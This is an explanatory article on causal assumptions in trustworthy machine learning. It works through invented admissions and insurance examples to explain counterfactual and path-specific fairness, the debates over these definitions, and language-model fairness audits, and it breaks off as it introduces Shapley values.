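# Causal assumptions in trustworthy machine learning, stated explicitly or left implicit

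## What a causal assumption is, and how a learning system can state or hide one

Trustworthy machine learning studies whether people can rely on models learned from data to treat groups of people fairly, keep working when conditions change, and give accounts of their outputs that someone can check. Claims about these properties usually depend on causal assumptions. A causal assumption is a claim, not established by the data alone, about which variables influence which or what would change under outside interference. Some researchers write their causal assumptions down, most often as a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Others, including most of those who build large language models, leave them implicit in their choice of data, training objective and test.

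### One table, two verdicts

An invented university has two departments. Department A admits 60% of the men and 60% of the women who apply to it, and department B admits 20% of each. A thousand men and a thousand women apply, with most of the men applying to one department and most of the women to the other.

| | Apply to A | A admits | Apply to B | B admits | Total admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
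| Men | 800 | 480 | 200 | 40 | 520 (52%) |
| Women | 200 | 120 | 800 | 160 | 280 (28%) |

Women are 24 percentage points behind on the overall rates, but there is no gap within any department. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in pooled data vanishes or reverses within the subgroups.

In 1973, the graduate division of the University of California, Berkeley admitted about 44.2% of 8,442 male applicants and 34.6% of 4,321 female applicants (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025, *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*). In 1975, Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell examined the figures department by department, found no significant difference between the sexes, and concluded that the admissions committees showed no pattern of discrimination. Women had applied more often to departments that were hard to get into.

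*The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) points out that the overall rates reflect every route from sex to admission, including the one through choice of department, while the within-department rates reflect only the direct route. Which comparison is right therefore depends on whether sex may legitimately affect admission through choice of department. If women simply prefer the subjects taught in B, many people would accept the 24-point gap. If women avoid department A because it has a reputation for treating them badly, the same gap looks like discrimination that happened before anyone applied. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, add that conditioning on department makes sense only because people understand department to be a cause of admission. They also hold that one can still judge the Berkeley outcome unfair because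 of whatever steered women towards crowded and poorly funded fields.

### Writing the assumptions down

A causal graph is a diagram of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect, with no cycles. For the invented university it has three variables: sex (S), department (D) and admission (Y). Arrows run from S to D, from D to Y, and from S to Y. Department is a mediator here, a variable through which another variable has its effect. A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable:

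$$S = f_S(U_S), \qquad D = f_D(S, U_D), \qquad Y = f_Y(S, D, U_Y)$$

Each U stands for everything unmeasured that affects its variable, and the three U's are independent of one another by assumption. Leaving an arrow out of a causal graph is a stronger claim than drawing one, because a missing arrow rules out an influence that a drawn arrow would only allow.

This model lets us split the 24-point gap between the two routes. If women applied to departments in the same proportions as men, their admission rate would be 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52%, the same as the men's, so under this model the whole gap comes from the route through department.

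That calculation already describes an intervention, which means setting a variable to a value from outside rather than observing that it has that value. This is written do(D = A). In the equations, an intervention replaces one line and leaves the others unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains that when we observe a variable taking its value in the ordinary way, we also learn something about its causes and about the other effects of those causes, but we don't learn this when we force the value. Under the three equations above, the distinction makes no practical difference to admission. Women who choose A get in 60% of the time, and so would women assigned to A at random.

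### A common cause that nobody recorded

The statistician William Kruskal objected to the Berkeley analysis on this point, arguing that something such as state of residence could affect both where people apply and whether they get in. Such a common cause is called a confounder, and it makes two variables correlate even if neither affects the other.

A second set of invented numbers shows how an unrecorded confounder can hide a penalty against women. Suppose 40% of each sex is well prepared in mathematics. All 400 well-prepared men apply to A, along with 400 other men. Only 200 women apply to A, all of them well prepared. A admits 80% of well-prepared men and 40% of other men, but only 60% of well-prepared women, and it would admit only 20% of any other women who applied. A woman therefore faces a 20-point penalty at either level of preparation. Yet A still admits 320 + 160 = 480 of 800 men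 and 120 of 200 women, which is 60% of each. Department B can apply a smaller penalty in the same way and still admit 20% of each sex, so every entry in the table stays the same.

In this version, observing and intervening give different admission rates. Women who choose A still have a 60% chance of admission, but if someone assigned a random sample of applicants to A, the department would admit 56% of the men and 36% of the women.

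The within-department comparison fails because department is now a collider, a variable with arrows coming in from two others, here sex and preparation. Sex and preparation are unrelated among all applicants but strongly related among A's applicants, where half the men and all the women are well prepared. Looking only at people who share a value of a collider creates a correlation between its causes. Controlling for department therefore introduces an error that the comparison across all applicants did not have.

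Bhadane and colleagues give limits for the direct effect of sex, which show how far off the within-department comparison could be. The direct effect is the change in the chance of admission if one could set an applicant's sex while holding department fixed by intervention. They assume that nothing confounds sex but allow any hidden common cause of department and admission. The lower limit for department A is the share of all women whom A admits (12%), plus the share of all men whom A rejects (32%), minus 100%. The upper limit is 100% minus the share of all women whom A rejects (8%), minus the share of all men whom A admits (48%). For the figures in the table, the direct effect of being a woman is between −56 and +44 points in department A and between −68 and +32 in department B, and both ranges include the 20-point penalty.

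Bhadane and colleagues tested whether any model without a direct effect of sex could have produced the real Berkeley data from the six largest departments. They drew a million plausible versions of the underlying probabilities, and every one passed. Given their other assumptions, a failure would have shown unfairness, but a pass means only that the data could have come from either a fair or an unfair process. They conclude that fairness at Berkeley is "undecidable" from these records, whereas the 1975 analysis found in the committees' favour. They used far fewer departments than the 1975 analysis, but they attribute the different verdict to a single assumption. They allow for an unmeasured common cause, which the earlier analysis did not.

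### What would have happened to one applicant

A counterfactual question is about what would have happened to the same individual if some variable had been different. For example, would department A have admitted a particular woman whom department B rejected?

In the simple model, with no hidden preparation, a random woman assigned to A has a 60% chance of admission. But B rejected this woman, and that is evidence about her. If both departments rank people on the same score, spread evenly from 0 to 100, and A admits everyone above 40 while B admits everyone above 80, then her score is below 80. Half of that range lies above 40, so her chance at A is 50%. If each department instead draws lots separately, her rejection by B carries no information about A, and her chance is still 60%.

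Both stories have the same graph and imply the same results for every intervention on sex or department. They differ only in how the noise enters the equation for admission. The graph alone is not enough to answer a counterfactual question, because one has to update beliefs about the noise from what actually happened, then make the change, then recompute. Fairness definitions based on how a decision would have gone had the same person been of another sex therefore need assumptions beyond the graph. Counterfactual fairness is the best known of these definitions.

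### Why the data do not pick the graph

In the table, sex and admission are correlated, but the correlation disappears once department is held fixed. That pattern fits a chain from sex to department to admission, the reversed chain from admission to department to sex, and a graph in which department causes both sex and admission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such a set of graphs a Markov equivalence class. Without further assumptions, independence patterns in data can narrow the choice to a class but can't distinguish between the graphs in it.

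Some of the further assumptions are easy to justify. Choosing a department doesn't determine an applicant's sex, and admission comes after application, so time order rules out both rival graphs. Given time order and some technical conditions, the probabilities determine the graph, but only if there are no hidden common causes. Analysts often also assume faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only when the graph requires it, never because two influences happen to cancel. The example with hidden preparation violates this assumption because the penalty and the better preparation of A's women cancel exactly. Someone who assumes faithfulness would take the equal rates as evidence for the simple graph. It is reasonable to prefer explanations without coincidences, but this is still an assumption, and in a finite sample a rough cancellation is as hard to detect as an exact one.

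Identification is the step that connects assumptions to numbers: showing that a causal quantity can be computed from the available data under stated assumptions. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, work through a case from child welfare. Hotline workers decide whether to investigate a report about a child, and a model is supposed to predict the risk of another report within six months if they do not investigate. Past records mix children whom workers investigated with children whom they did not, and an investigation may itself have lowered the risk. Write T = 0 for no investigation, X for the recorded features, Y for the recorded outcome (1 if another report follows, 0 if not) and Y(0) for the outcome without an investigation. Then:

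$$\Pr(Y(0)=1 \mid X) = \Pr(Y(0)=1 \mid T=0, X) = \Pr(Y=1 \mid T=0, X)$$

The first equality needs ignorability, which means that among children with the same recorded features, the decision to investigate is unrelated to how the child would have fared without an investigation. It also needs overlap, meaning that for every kind of child the model will score, the records include some whom workers did not investigate. The second equality holds because, for children who were not investigated, the recorded outcome is the outcome without an investigation. In practice, this means training only on uninvestigated cases, which takes one line of code. If workers acted on things they heard on the telephone that never reached the database, ignorability fails, and the code still runs but returns the wrong risks.

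Zhang and Coston asked 11 language models to write such code for child welfare, healthcare and employment, and scored 9,240 responses. In one condition, the prompt told the models to train on untreated cases only. Nearly all did so, but only 2.4% of the older models' correct analyses and 21.1% of the newer models' named any assumption that the procedure requires. Since the prompt dictated the procedure, these figures probably reflect how often the models state assumptions unprompted more than whether they can identify them. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, named an assumption in 29 of its 30 child-welfare responses. Without any hint about the problem, the newer models chose a suitable procedure in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of healthcare ones. A plain description of how decisions affect outcomes raised that to 99% or more. So current models can often work out which analysis a situation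 calls for, but they mostly leave out the condition under which the analysis is right, which a reader would need in order to dispute it.

*Causal Inference: A Tale of Three Frameworks* (2025) reviews three notations for writing such conditions. Potential outcomes (the Y(0) above) keep observed actions apart from hypothetical ones. Structural models emphasize that mechanisms stay the same under intervention. Graphs express causal assumptions as statements about independence. In interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) asks authors to name their identification strategy and list the assumptions behind it, whatever notation they use.

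### Fairness, robustness and explainability as responses to change

Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution*, put the main goals of trustworthy machine learning into a single form. Start from the process that generates the data and a set of permitted changes to it. A model satisfies an invariance requirement if its behaviour or performance stays stable under all of those changes. Their definitions differ in what changes:

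- Fairness: the model's behaviour stays the same when a protected attribute such as sex changes, either overall or among people with the same true outcome.
- Robustness: the model's error stays within bounds across environments, meaning settings such as hospitals or countries whose data differ.
- Explainability: the output responds in a predictable way to relevant changes in the input and does not respond to irrelevant ones.

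Privacy fits the same form, with the change being the addition or removal of one person's data.

The admissions table shows how much these definitions leave unspecified. The condition "stays the same when sex changes" fails if department can change with sex, and passes if department is held fixed and there is no hidden confounder. A model that predicts admission from sex alone is not robust. It does better than chance at this university but would be useless at one where men and women apply to both departments in equal numbers, because each sex would be admitted 40% of the time. Sex is then a spurious feature, one that predicts the outcome in the training data through a relation that need not hold elsewhere. An explanation that tells a rejected woman she should have applied to A makes a claim about do(D = A). For a typical woman, applying to A would mean a 60% chance of admission under one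 model above and 36% under the other.

Binkyte and colleagues argue that causal knowledge becomes necessary when several requirements of this sort, or one requirement and accuracy, must hold together, because someone then has to decide which correlations to keep. They do not claim that every requirement needs a causal model, since statistics alone are enough to equalise the overall admission rates.

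### Explicit and implicit approaches

Binkyte and colleagues distinguish explicit and implicit ways of putting causal assumptions into a learning system. An explicit approach represents causal structure directly, usually as a graph, and trains the model to satisfy constraints derived from that graph. An implicit approach encourages causal behaviour through data, training objectives or varied environments, without specifying a graph. A year earlier, in *Causality Is Key to Understand and Balance Multiple Goals in Trustworthy ML*, Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2025) drew a narrower contrast between learning under the constraints of a given graph and searching for features that predict the outcome in every environment. The rationale for the search is that an outcome's direct causes should keep predicting it when other parts of the system change.

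For a model that scores applicants, an explicit approach might block the arrow from sex to admission and leave the route through department open, so anyone who disagrees can point to the arrow they dispute. An implicit approach might add a copy of every application with the sex entry swapped and train the model to give the original and the copy the same score. The copy keeps its original department, so this procedure also treats the route through department as acceptable, although it appears to avoid that question and no document records the decision.

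Training on data from many universities would be another implicit approach. Binkyte and colleagues list some of its assumptions, including that the environments are diverse enough and that causal mechanisms stay stable between them. If the women who apply to A are better prepared than the men at every university in the collection, the equal admission rates will recur everywhere, and a method that looks for stable patterns will count this as one. The explicit approach can fail too, because a wrong graph leads to the wrong constraints, and few people could draw a credible graph for all the variables behind a paragraph of text.

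That last difficulty is the main reason implicit approaches dominate in foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. Developers build them in stages, and causal assumptions can enter at each one. In pre-training, the model learns from a very large general collection of text or images, and the assumptions lie in what the collection contains and how developers alter it, for instance by adding counterfactual examples. In post-training, developers adjust the model's behaviour with further examples, ratings and objectives, so the assumptions concern how outputs should respond when an input changes. Evaluation covers benchmarks and audits, including experiments that alter a model's internal parts to see what each contributes. Binkyte and colleagues describe a test that replaces "he" with "she" in a request for a recommendation letter and, like the duplicated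 applications, keeps the rest of the text fixed. The model should then produce an equivalent letter.

Statements about the stages themselves are causal too. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) argues that whether an extra data source improved a model's reasoning is a question about an intervention on its training. At the largest scale, the ideal experiment requires too much computation to run, so every practical substitute relies on assumptions that may be false.

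### Four views of what to do

Researchers disagree about how to handle causal assumptions in cases like the admissions table. Some want the university to publish its graph and state its position on the path through department and on hidden common causes, so that others can contest both. Others doubt that anyone can draw a trustworthy graph for realistic data, and would instead use varied environments and altered examples in training to produce the right behaviour. A third group, whose position Binkyte and colleagues call dominant, expects broader training and larger models to bring reliability without special causal methods. Some critics consider part of the exercise ill-founded because they doubt that sex or race, the variable at the start of the graph, is a separable cause that one could change while the rest of a person's life stayed the same.

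## The case for stating the causal model in fairness work

The argument for publishing the graph starts from a weakness in the usual alternative. Most fairness criteria in machine learning are observational: an auditor can compute them from records of people's attributes, outcomes and predictions, without taking a view on what caused what. Write S for a protected attribute such as sex or race, Y for the outcome of interest and Ŷ for the model's prediction or decision, with 1 as the favourable value. The two best-known criteria are demographic parity, which requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups, and equalised odds, which requires equal rates among people with the same true outcome:

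$$\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid S=0)=\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid S=1)$$

$$\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid S=0,\,Y=y)=\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid S=1,\,Y=y)\quad\text{for } y=0,1$$

The invented university admits 52% of men and 28% of women, so it fails demographic parity. Suppose half of each sex would finish the degree if admitted. Equalised odds requires men and women to have equal admission rates among those who would finish and among those who would not. Under this assumption, that would make their overall admission rates equal, so the university fails equalised odds too. It fails both criteria regardless of whether women prefer the subjects taught in department B or avoid department A because of its reputation, since neither formula includes the reason.

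Criteria of this kind can also fail to detect a penalty. The simple university and the version with hidden preparation produce the same table, so these criteria give the same result for both, even though the departments penalise women in the second.

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) proved a more general result in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*. Suppose an auditor knows the joint distribution of the protected attribute, the true outcome and all the features, and has an agreed list of the variables through which the attribute may legitimately act. Even then, no observational criterion can in general determine whether the most accurate predictor passes on an illegitimate influence. The same holds for the most accurate predictor that satisfies equalised odds. The proof uses two graphs that generate the same distribution but differ in whether the influence runs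 through a permitted variable. The distributions can be the same only if some influences cancel, which violates faithfulness. Kilbertus and colleagues argue that such cancellations are normal in this field because people who design fair predictors create them on purpose.

Another problem with equalised odds is that it treats the recorded outcome as the true one. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus et al., 2017) describes a city that predicts crime from arrest records. More police in a neighbourhood lead to more arrests there, and segregated housing links neighbourhood to race. A model can have equal error rates across races when measured against those records and still reproduce the pattern of policing.

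Under the US doctrine of disparate impact, a statistical gap is only the first step in a case, and an employer can defend the gap by showing that it comes from job-related criteria. Yu, Park and Moon (2026) conclude in *PopResume* that liability depends on which causal path produced the gap. Advocates of explicit graphs want the answer in a form that other people can check.

### Counterfactual fairness, worked through by hand

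Kusner and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually fair if its output for a person would have had the same distribution had that person belonged to another group. Let X be the person's other recorded features and U the unmeasured background factors. For every outcome y and every alternative value s′:

$$\Pr(\hat Y_{S\leftarrow s}(U)=y\mid X=x,S=s)=\Pr(\hat Y_{S\leftarrow s'}(U)=y\mid X=x,S=s)$$

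Both sides condition on the same evidence about the same person and differ only in the subscript, which shows the value an intervention assigns to S.

One of their examples concerns car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars more than other people do, but are no more aggressive. With illustrative numbers, let S be 1 for that group and 0 for everyone else, in equal shares, and let U be aggressiveness, with mean 0 and variance 1. X is the preference for red cars and Y is the accident cost relative to the average:

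$$X = 2S + U, \qquad Y = 3U$$

An insurer that leaves out race (S) and fits a least-squares line to X alone gets Ŷ = 1.5X − 1.5. An insurer that uses both variables gets Ŷ = 3X − 6S. For a driver with S = 1 and X = 2.5, the first model predicts 2.25 and the second predicts 1.5.

1. Infer the noise (Kusner and colleagues call this abduction). From the first equation, U = 2.5 − 2 = 0.5.
2. Change the attribute (action). Set S = 0 and leave U at 0.5.
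3. Recompute (prediction). The driver's preference for red cars becomes X = 0 + 0.5 = 0.5.

The race-blind formula gives 2.25 for the actual driver and −0.75 for the counterfactual one, so it is not counterfactually fair. The formula that includes race gives 1.5 for both (7.5 − 6 and 1.5 − 0), so it is counterfactually fair, and 1.5 is also the driver's true expected cost. Removing the protected attribute from the inputs, an approach known as fairness through unawareness, introduced the unfairness.

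This works because race has no effect on accidents in the model. If the second equation were Y = 3U + S, the same regression would give 3X − 5S, which equals 3U + S and changes by 1 when S changes. A counterfactually fair insurer would have to predict from U alone and ignore a real difference in cost. Kusner and colleagues accept this because such an effect may come from a world that punishes people for things outside their control. The definition therefore includes the moral judgement that the attribute should not affect the prediction by any route.

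Kusner and colleagues argue for asking about individuals because comparing Ŷ under do(S = 0) and do(S = 1), though it needs weaker assumptions, only constrains an average. A model could pass this comparison while discriminating strongly against half of a group and strongly in favour of the other half.

The method of Kusner and colleagues has three levels. At level 1, the modeller uses only features that the protected attribute does not affect, which requires a partial causal ordering but no equations. Level 2 adds hidden background variables with assumed probability distributions. Level 3 assumes deterministic equations with additive noise, as in the car example, and uses the noise terms as inputs. They acknowledge that, in general, even experiments on every variable could not refute the equations used at the higher levels.

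"Counterfactual Fairness" tests its method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, predicting first-year grades from entrance-exam scores and earlier grades. The paper assumes that race and sex affect all three, which rules out level 1, because that level uses only variables that race and sex don't affect. Level 2 postulates a hidden variable, "knowledge", that affects all three and is independent of race and sex. Level 3 regresses exam scores and earlier grades on race and sex, then predicts first-year grades from the residuals.

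| Model | Inputs | Prediction error (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | All features, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | Exam score and earlier grades | 0.894 |
| Level 2 | Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |
| Level 3 | Residuals | 0.918 |

The fair models' errors were only 5 to 6% larger than the full model's. The experiment's evidence on fairness is weaker. To check the two ordinary models, Kusner and colleagues simulated students from the fitted level 2 model with race or sex changed, and found that the full model's predictions shifted with race but barely with sex. That check assumes the level 2 model is true. If unequal schooling has left some groups knowing less on arrival, the model is wrong to treat knowledge as independent of race, and the error would not show up in the table.

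### Resolving variables and proxies

Kilbertus and colleagues wanted criteria that did not require a counterfactual for each individual. They ask the modeller to label variables in the graph. A variable is resolving if the protected attribute influences it in a way the modeller accepts as non-discriminatory. A prediction shows unresolved discrimination if a directed path runs from the attribute to the prediction without passing through a resolving variable. At the invented university, a direct arrow from sex to admission is always a problem, but the path through department is a problem only if department does not count as resolving.

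This is a sceptical rule, since every path is suspect until someone justifies it. Kilbertus and colleagues also offer a benevolent rule, which allows every path except those through a proxy, meaning a variable such as a name that the attribute affects and that should not count. A predictor R shows no proxy discrimination based on proxy P if intervening on the proxy leaves its distribution unchanged:

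$$\Pr(R\mid do(P=p))=\Pr(R\mid do(P=p'))\quad\text{for all } p,p'$$

Suppose an applicant's name P affects an interviewer's rating X, with X = αS + 0.5P + N, where N is noise, and a hiring score R gives the rating a weight of 2. Hiding the name from the scoring model doesn't remove its influence, because each unit of P still changes the score by 2 × 0.5 = 1 through the rating. Giving the model the name with a weight of −1, so that R = 2X − P, cancels this effect. Hiding a proxy such as the name is enough only if it affects none of the features.

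The score still carries the direct influence of S on the rating, which the benevolent rule permits. A sceptic who wants to remove that influence too needs more data. Kilbertus's 2021 thesis, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, explains that a predictor without access to the protected attribute generally can't remove the attribute's unresolved influence without also removing its resolved influence.

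Proxies for race are attractive partly because an experimenter can change the name on an application, whereas changing someone's race is much harder to define. But *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) surveys earlier uses of "proxy discrimination" and finds no one clear definition. Those uses variously rely on statistical dependence, causal effects and intentions.

### Judging the paths one at a time

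Labelling variables is a quicker alternative to judging every causal path. In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) define discrimination as an effect of a sensitive variable on the outcome along chosen causal paths, and learn a fair model by constrained optimisation.

Suppose instead that each department in the invented university admits women at a rate 10 points below its rate for men. Men still get in 52% of the time overall, but women now get in 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18% of the time, a gap of 34 points. If women faced these same admission rates but applied to departments as men do, they would get in 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42% of the time. The direct effect of being a woman is therefore 42 − 52 = −10 points, and the indirect effect through department is 18 − 42 = −24 points. A university that accepts the indirect effect needs to remove only the 10 points, whereas demographic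 parity would require removing all 34.

The same idea works for one person and one path. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, set out a model in which race affects educational opportunity E, opportunity affects academic preparation M, and both affect a test score T:

$$M = E + U_M, \qquad T = 50 + 4E + 4M + EM + 7U_T$$

An applicant from the disadvantaged group with E = 0, U_M = 1 and U_T = 0 has M = 1 and scores 54. In the other group, the same applicant would have had E = 1, and therefore M = 2 and a score of 64. An admissions committee might accept the part of this difference that reflects real preparation but reject the part that reflects, say, access to test coaching. To isolate the coaching part, the committee sets E to 1 in the equation for T but keeps M at 1, which gives a score of 59. The direct path from E to T,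 which the committee rejects, therefore accounts for 5 of the 10 points.

*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa, 2018) gives a recursive rule for such calculations on larger graphs and shows that some path effects can't be identified when a common cause is unobserved. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) lists other causal definitions as special cases of a path-specific one. Counterfactual fairness, for instance, is the case that forbids every path and conditions on all of a person's features.

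Here is what a modeller has to supply for each criterion:

| Criterion | Graph | Equations | Hidden confounding | Moral judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | Which variables the attribute affects | Needed, including how noise enters, unless the model uses only unaffected features | None between the attribute and the features, in the usual versions | Every effect of the attribute is unfair |
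| No unresolved discrimination | All directed paths from attribute to prediction | Needed to remove the influence, not to define it | Would bias the fitted equations | Which variables excuse an influence |
| No proxy discrimination | All directed paths from proxy to prediction | Needed to remove the influence, not to define it | Would bias the fitted equations | Which variables count as proxies |
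| Path-specific fairness | The mediators and their order | Sometimes replaceable by independence assumptions | None that blocks identification of the chosen paths | A verdict on each path |

Researchers keep trying to weaken the assumptions about confounding. In lending, race may affect both an applicant's finances and other factors that influence the decision, which breaks the standard assumption for separating direct from indirect effects. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) replaces the usual effects with versions that can be identified under a weaker assumption. These versions give conservative bounds on the usual effects if the indirect effect runs in one direction.

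### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that counterfactual fairness basically reduces to a one-line statistical test. If they are right, there is little reason to write down a causal graph.

One half of their argument is that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity. A counterfactually fair predictor relies on background factors that are independent of the protected attribute, so its predictions are independent of the attribute too. Bhadane and colleagues prove the same implication for the Berkeley admissions graph without confounding. Under basic counterfactual fairness, the invented university's 24-point gap is therefore unfair even if women simply prefer department B's subjects. Kusner and colleagues anticipated such cases with a path-dependent version of their definition,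 and suggested that one might not treat sex as a protected attribute at all where applicants choose their department freely.

In the other direction, we can start with any predictor that satisfies demographic parity, declare its output to be the estimate of the hidden background variable, and define a new predictor that returns this variable unchanged. The new predictor is counterfactually fair because changing the attribute doesn't change the background variable.

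Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, rejects this step. Silva, who introduced counterfactual fairness with three others, objects that calling a computed number a cause does not make it one. His counterexample scores people by their standing within their own group. Suppose men average 60 on a test and women average 50, both with a standard deviation of 10. A woman who scores 60 is one standard deviation above the women's mean, so she gets +1. These standardized scores have the same distribution in each group, so demographic parity holds.

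If people keep their rank exactly, she would have scored 70 as a man, which is again +1. If the correlation between a person's two potential scores is 0.5, her expected score as a man is 65, or +0.5, with considerable spread around it. Only the first case is counterfactually fair. No experiment can measure the correlation, because nobody takes the test as both a man and a woman.

Silva is right about the mathematics. Counterfactual fairness doesn't always imply parity either, because it allows a predictor to use a variable that is correlated with the attribute but not caused by it, and parity may not. But the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Rosenblatt and Witter say that they consider someone who is free to choose the causal model, and they cite the result that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness once the model is fixed. Their construction shows that an organisation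 that invents its own background variables can certify any predictor that satisfies parity as counterfactually fair, so in an audit the graph and the equations need independent support.

They also report that two simple parity algorithms beat three existing algorithms for counterfactual fairness on fairness, accuracy and speed. Silva disputes the comparison, partly because their version of level 1 drops only the protected attribute and keeps every variable it affects. Counterfactual fairness was meant to replace that approach.

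### When the constraint makes the result worse

Another objection concerns how enforcing the constraint affects people, even if the causal model is right. Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 applicants to a college with places for half of them. A third of the applicants belonged to a group with fewer educational opportunities, and the college saw only race and test score. It valued admitting each applicant at their chance of graduating, plus 0.25 for members of the disadvantaged group.

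The best admissions policy computed under each causal definition was strongly Pareto dominated, meaning that some other policy produced both more graduates and a more diverse class. Under counterfactual fairness, and under path-specific fairness with the test-score path forbidden, the best policy was a lottery that admitted each applicant with a probability of one half.

The result is a lottery because everyone must have the same chance of admission. Suppose the highest chance any applicant has is 90%. Fairness requires that the applicants with this chance would also average 90% if their race were different. Since nobody has more than 90%, every applicant they could have been in the other group must have exactly 90%. If any test score is possible in that counterfactual world, this covers the whole of the other group, and repeating the argument covers everyone. The limit on places then determines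 the shared probability.

Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that domination occurs beyond their simulation, for almost every distribution that meets some technical conditions. An efficient policy has one cut-off score per group. With two groups and a fixed number of places, choosing one cut-off determines the other, but the fairness definitions typically impose several constraints, which a single choice could satisfy only by coincidence.

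The "everyone" who prefers the alternative includes only decision-makers who agree on how to rank applicants within each group and differ only in how much they value diversity. It excludes someone who values equal treatment for its own sake, and an applicant with a low score, who does better in a lottery.

The lottery also depends on how noisy the counterfactuals are. If changing race shifted every test score by the same constant, a policy whose cut-offs differ by that constant would be fair and quite selective. The car-insurance example makes this assumption, which also matches the case in Silva's counterexample where people keep their rank. So how useful counterfactual fairness is here depends on the part of the model that data can't test. Nilforoshan and colleagues think exact shifts would be exceptional in practice, which seems right for test scores.

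Finally, Silva distinguishes predictions from decisions. Counterfactual fairness was meant for predictions, and a college can combine a fair prediction with other aims when it decides whom to admit. The distinction helps, but many organisations will turn a score directly into a decision.

Nilforoshan and colleagues obtain an analogous result for ordinary equalised odds, so the statistical criteria are open to a similar objection. They propose stating the desired outcomes, including diversity, and choosing the policy that best achieves them. This still requires causal knowledge, because one must estimate how each applicant would do if admitted. Their argument is more against using a causal graph to constrain decisions than against having one.

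### Causal fairness for language models

Most fairness tests of language models, like the one with the recommendation letter, swap a demographic term in the prompt. Parziale, Catolino and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, generate such variants systematically and measure how similar the responses are in meaning. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) turns the comparison into a training objective, again keeping all other content fixed. Both use the vocabulary of counterfactual fairness but, like the duplicated applications, address only the direct effect of the stated attribute. In the full counterfactual, a person's education and work history might also have been different.

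*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) tries to include those further changes, and then corrects a model by altering its internal activity. It uses another language model to write the counterfactuals instead of a structural causal model, assuming that the language model has absorbed enough causal knowledge from its training text. An auditor can count how often these counterfactuals violate known dependencies, but whether the correction works depends on a causal model that nobody has written down.

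Yu and colleagues state their causal model as a graph that sorts the mediators into job-relevant qualifications and demographic proxies. They built 60,884 synthetic résumés for five occupations from US population statistics, so that education, experience, names and addresses vary with sex and race roughly as they do in the population. They then had language models, some of which also read images, score the résumés from 0 to 100, and split the effect of sex or race on the scores by causal path. In 53 of 120 test cases, both qualifications and proxies carried a significant effect. In 6 cases, direct and indirect effects nearly cancelled, so comparing average scores would not have revealed either one.

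Yu and colleagues' most striking result, a direct effect in 49 of the 80 cases where the résumé did not state the applicant's sex or race, needs more caution. They attribute it to models inferring the attribute from names and other clues. But in those résumés the attribute can reach the model only through the name, address, education and experience, which are all mediators in their graph, so an exact analysis should find no direct effect. They merge variables with many categories into broader groups before estimating, so some of the "direct" effect is probably an effect of names that the grouping missed. The models do seem to respond to demographic clues, but how much of the effect travels along each path is less certain. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, are also well behind current ones.

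Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026), in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, use a causal graph to control what a language model writes. In their main example, an analyst who needs fictional applicants to test an employment service requests a story about a 40-year-old woman that includes her education, employment and salary. The analyst wants no direct effect of sex on employment or salary, but accepts differences that come through education. The system extracts the variables from the request, estimates their distribution from census data, and takes a causal graph from a library or prompts a language model to propose one. It then removes the effects the analyst rejected, draws a set of values from the adjusted distribution, and prompts the language model to write a story with exactly those values.

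They tested this with four open models on three national surveys and one synthetic population. When they removed every effect, the remaining gap between groups was statistically indistinguishable from zero in all 20 comparisons. When they allowed the path through education on the synthetic data, part of the salary gap remained, as intended. The method works largely because the language model chooses only the wording, not the facts. It therefore needs a credible graph and representative data on the relevant population, which may not exist. Okanović and colleagues warn that if a language model proposes the graph, an expert may have to correct it.

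## The case for stating the causal model when explaining decisions

Fairness criteria assess a decision, but the person it affects often wants an explanation. Suppose a lender's model rejects a woman's loan application. She may ask why the model rejected it, perhaps because she suspects that it counted her address against her. She may also ask what she could change so that her next application succeeds. Anyone with access to the model can investigate the first question by feeding it altered inputs. The answer to the second also depends on how her salary, savings and debts affect one another, and the model has no information about that.

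König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, link the two questions to different purposes. Someone contesting a decision needs an explanation that is true to the model, while someone acting to reverse it needs one that is true to the world. Binkyte and colleagues write that explainability "comes pre-packaged with the causal framework". That is a fair description of explanations for reversing a decision, but contesting one requires hardly any causal knowledge.

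### Dividing the credit among the inputs

A common way to explain a single output is to divide the credit for it among the input features. Shapley values, which come from game theory, do this by adding features one at a time, recording how much each changes the expected output, and averaging over all possible orders. With n features in a set N, feature i receives

$$\phi_i=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|T|}}\,\big[v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T)\big]$$

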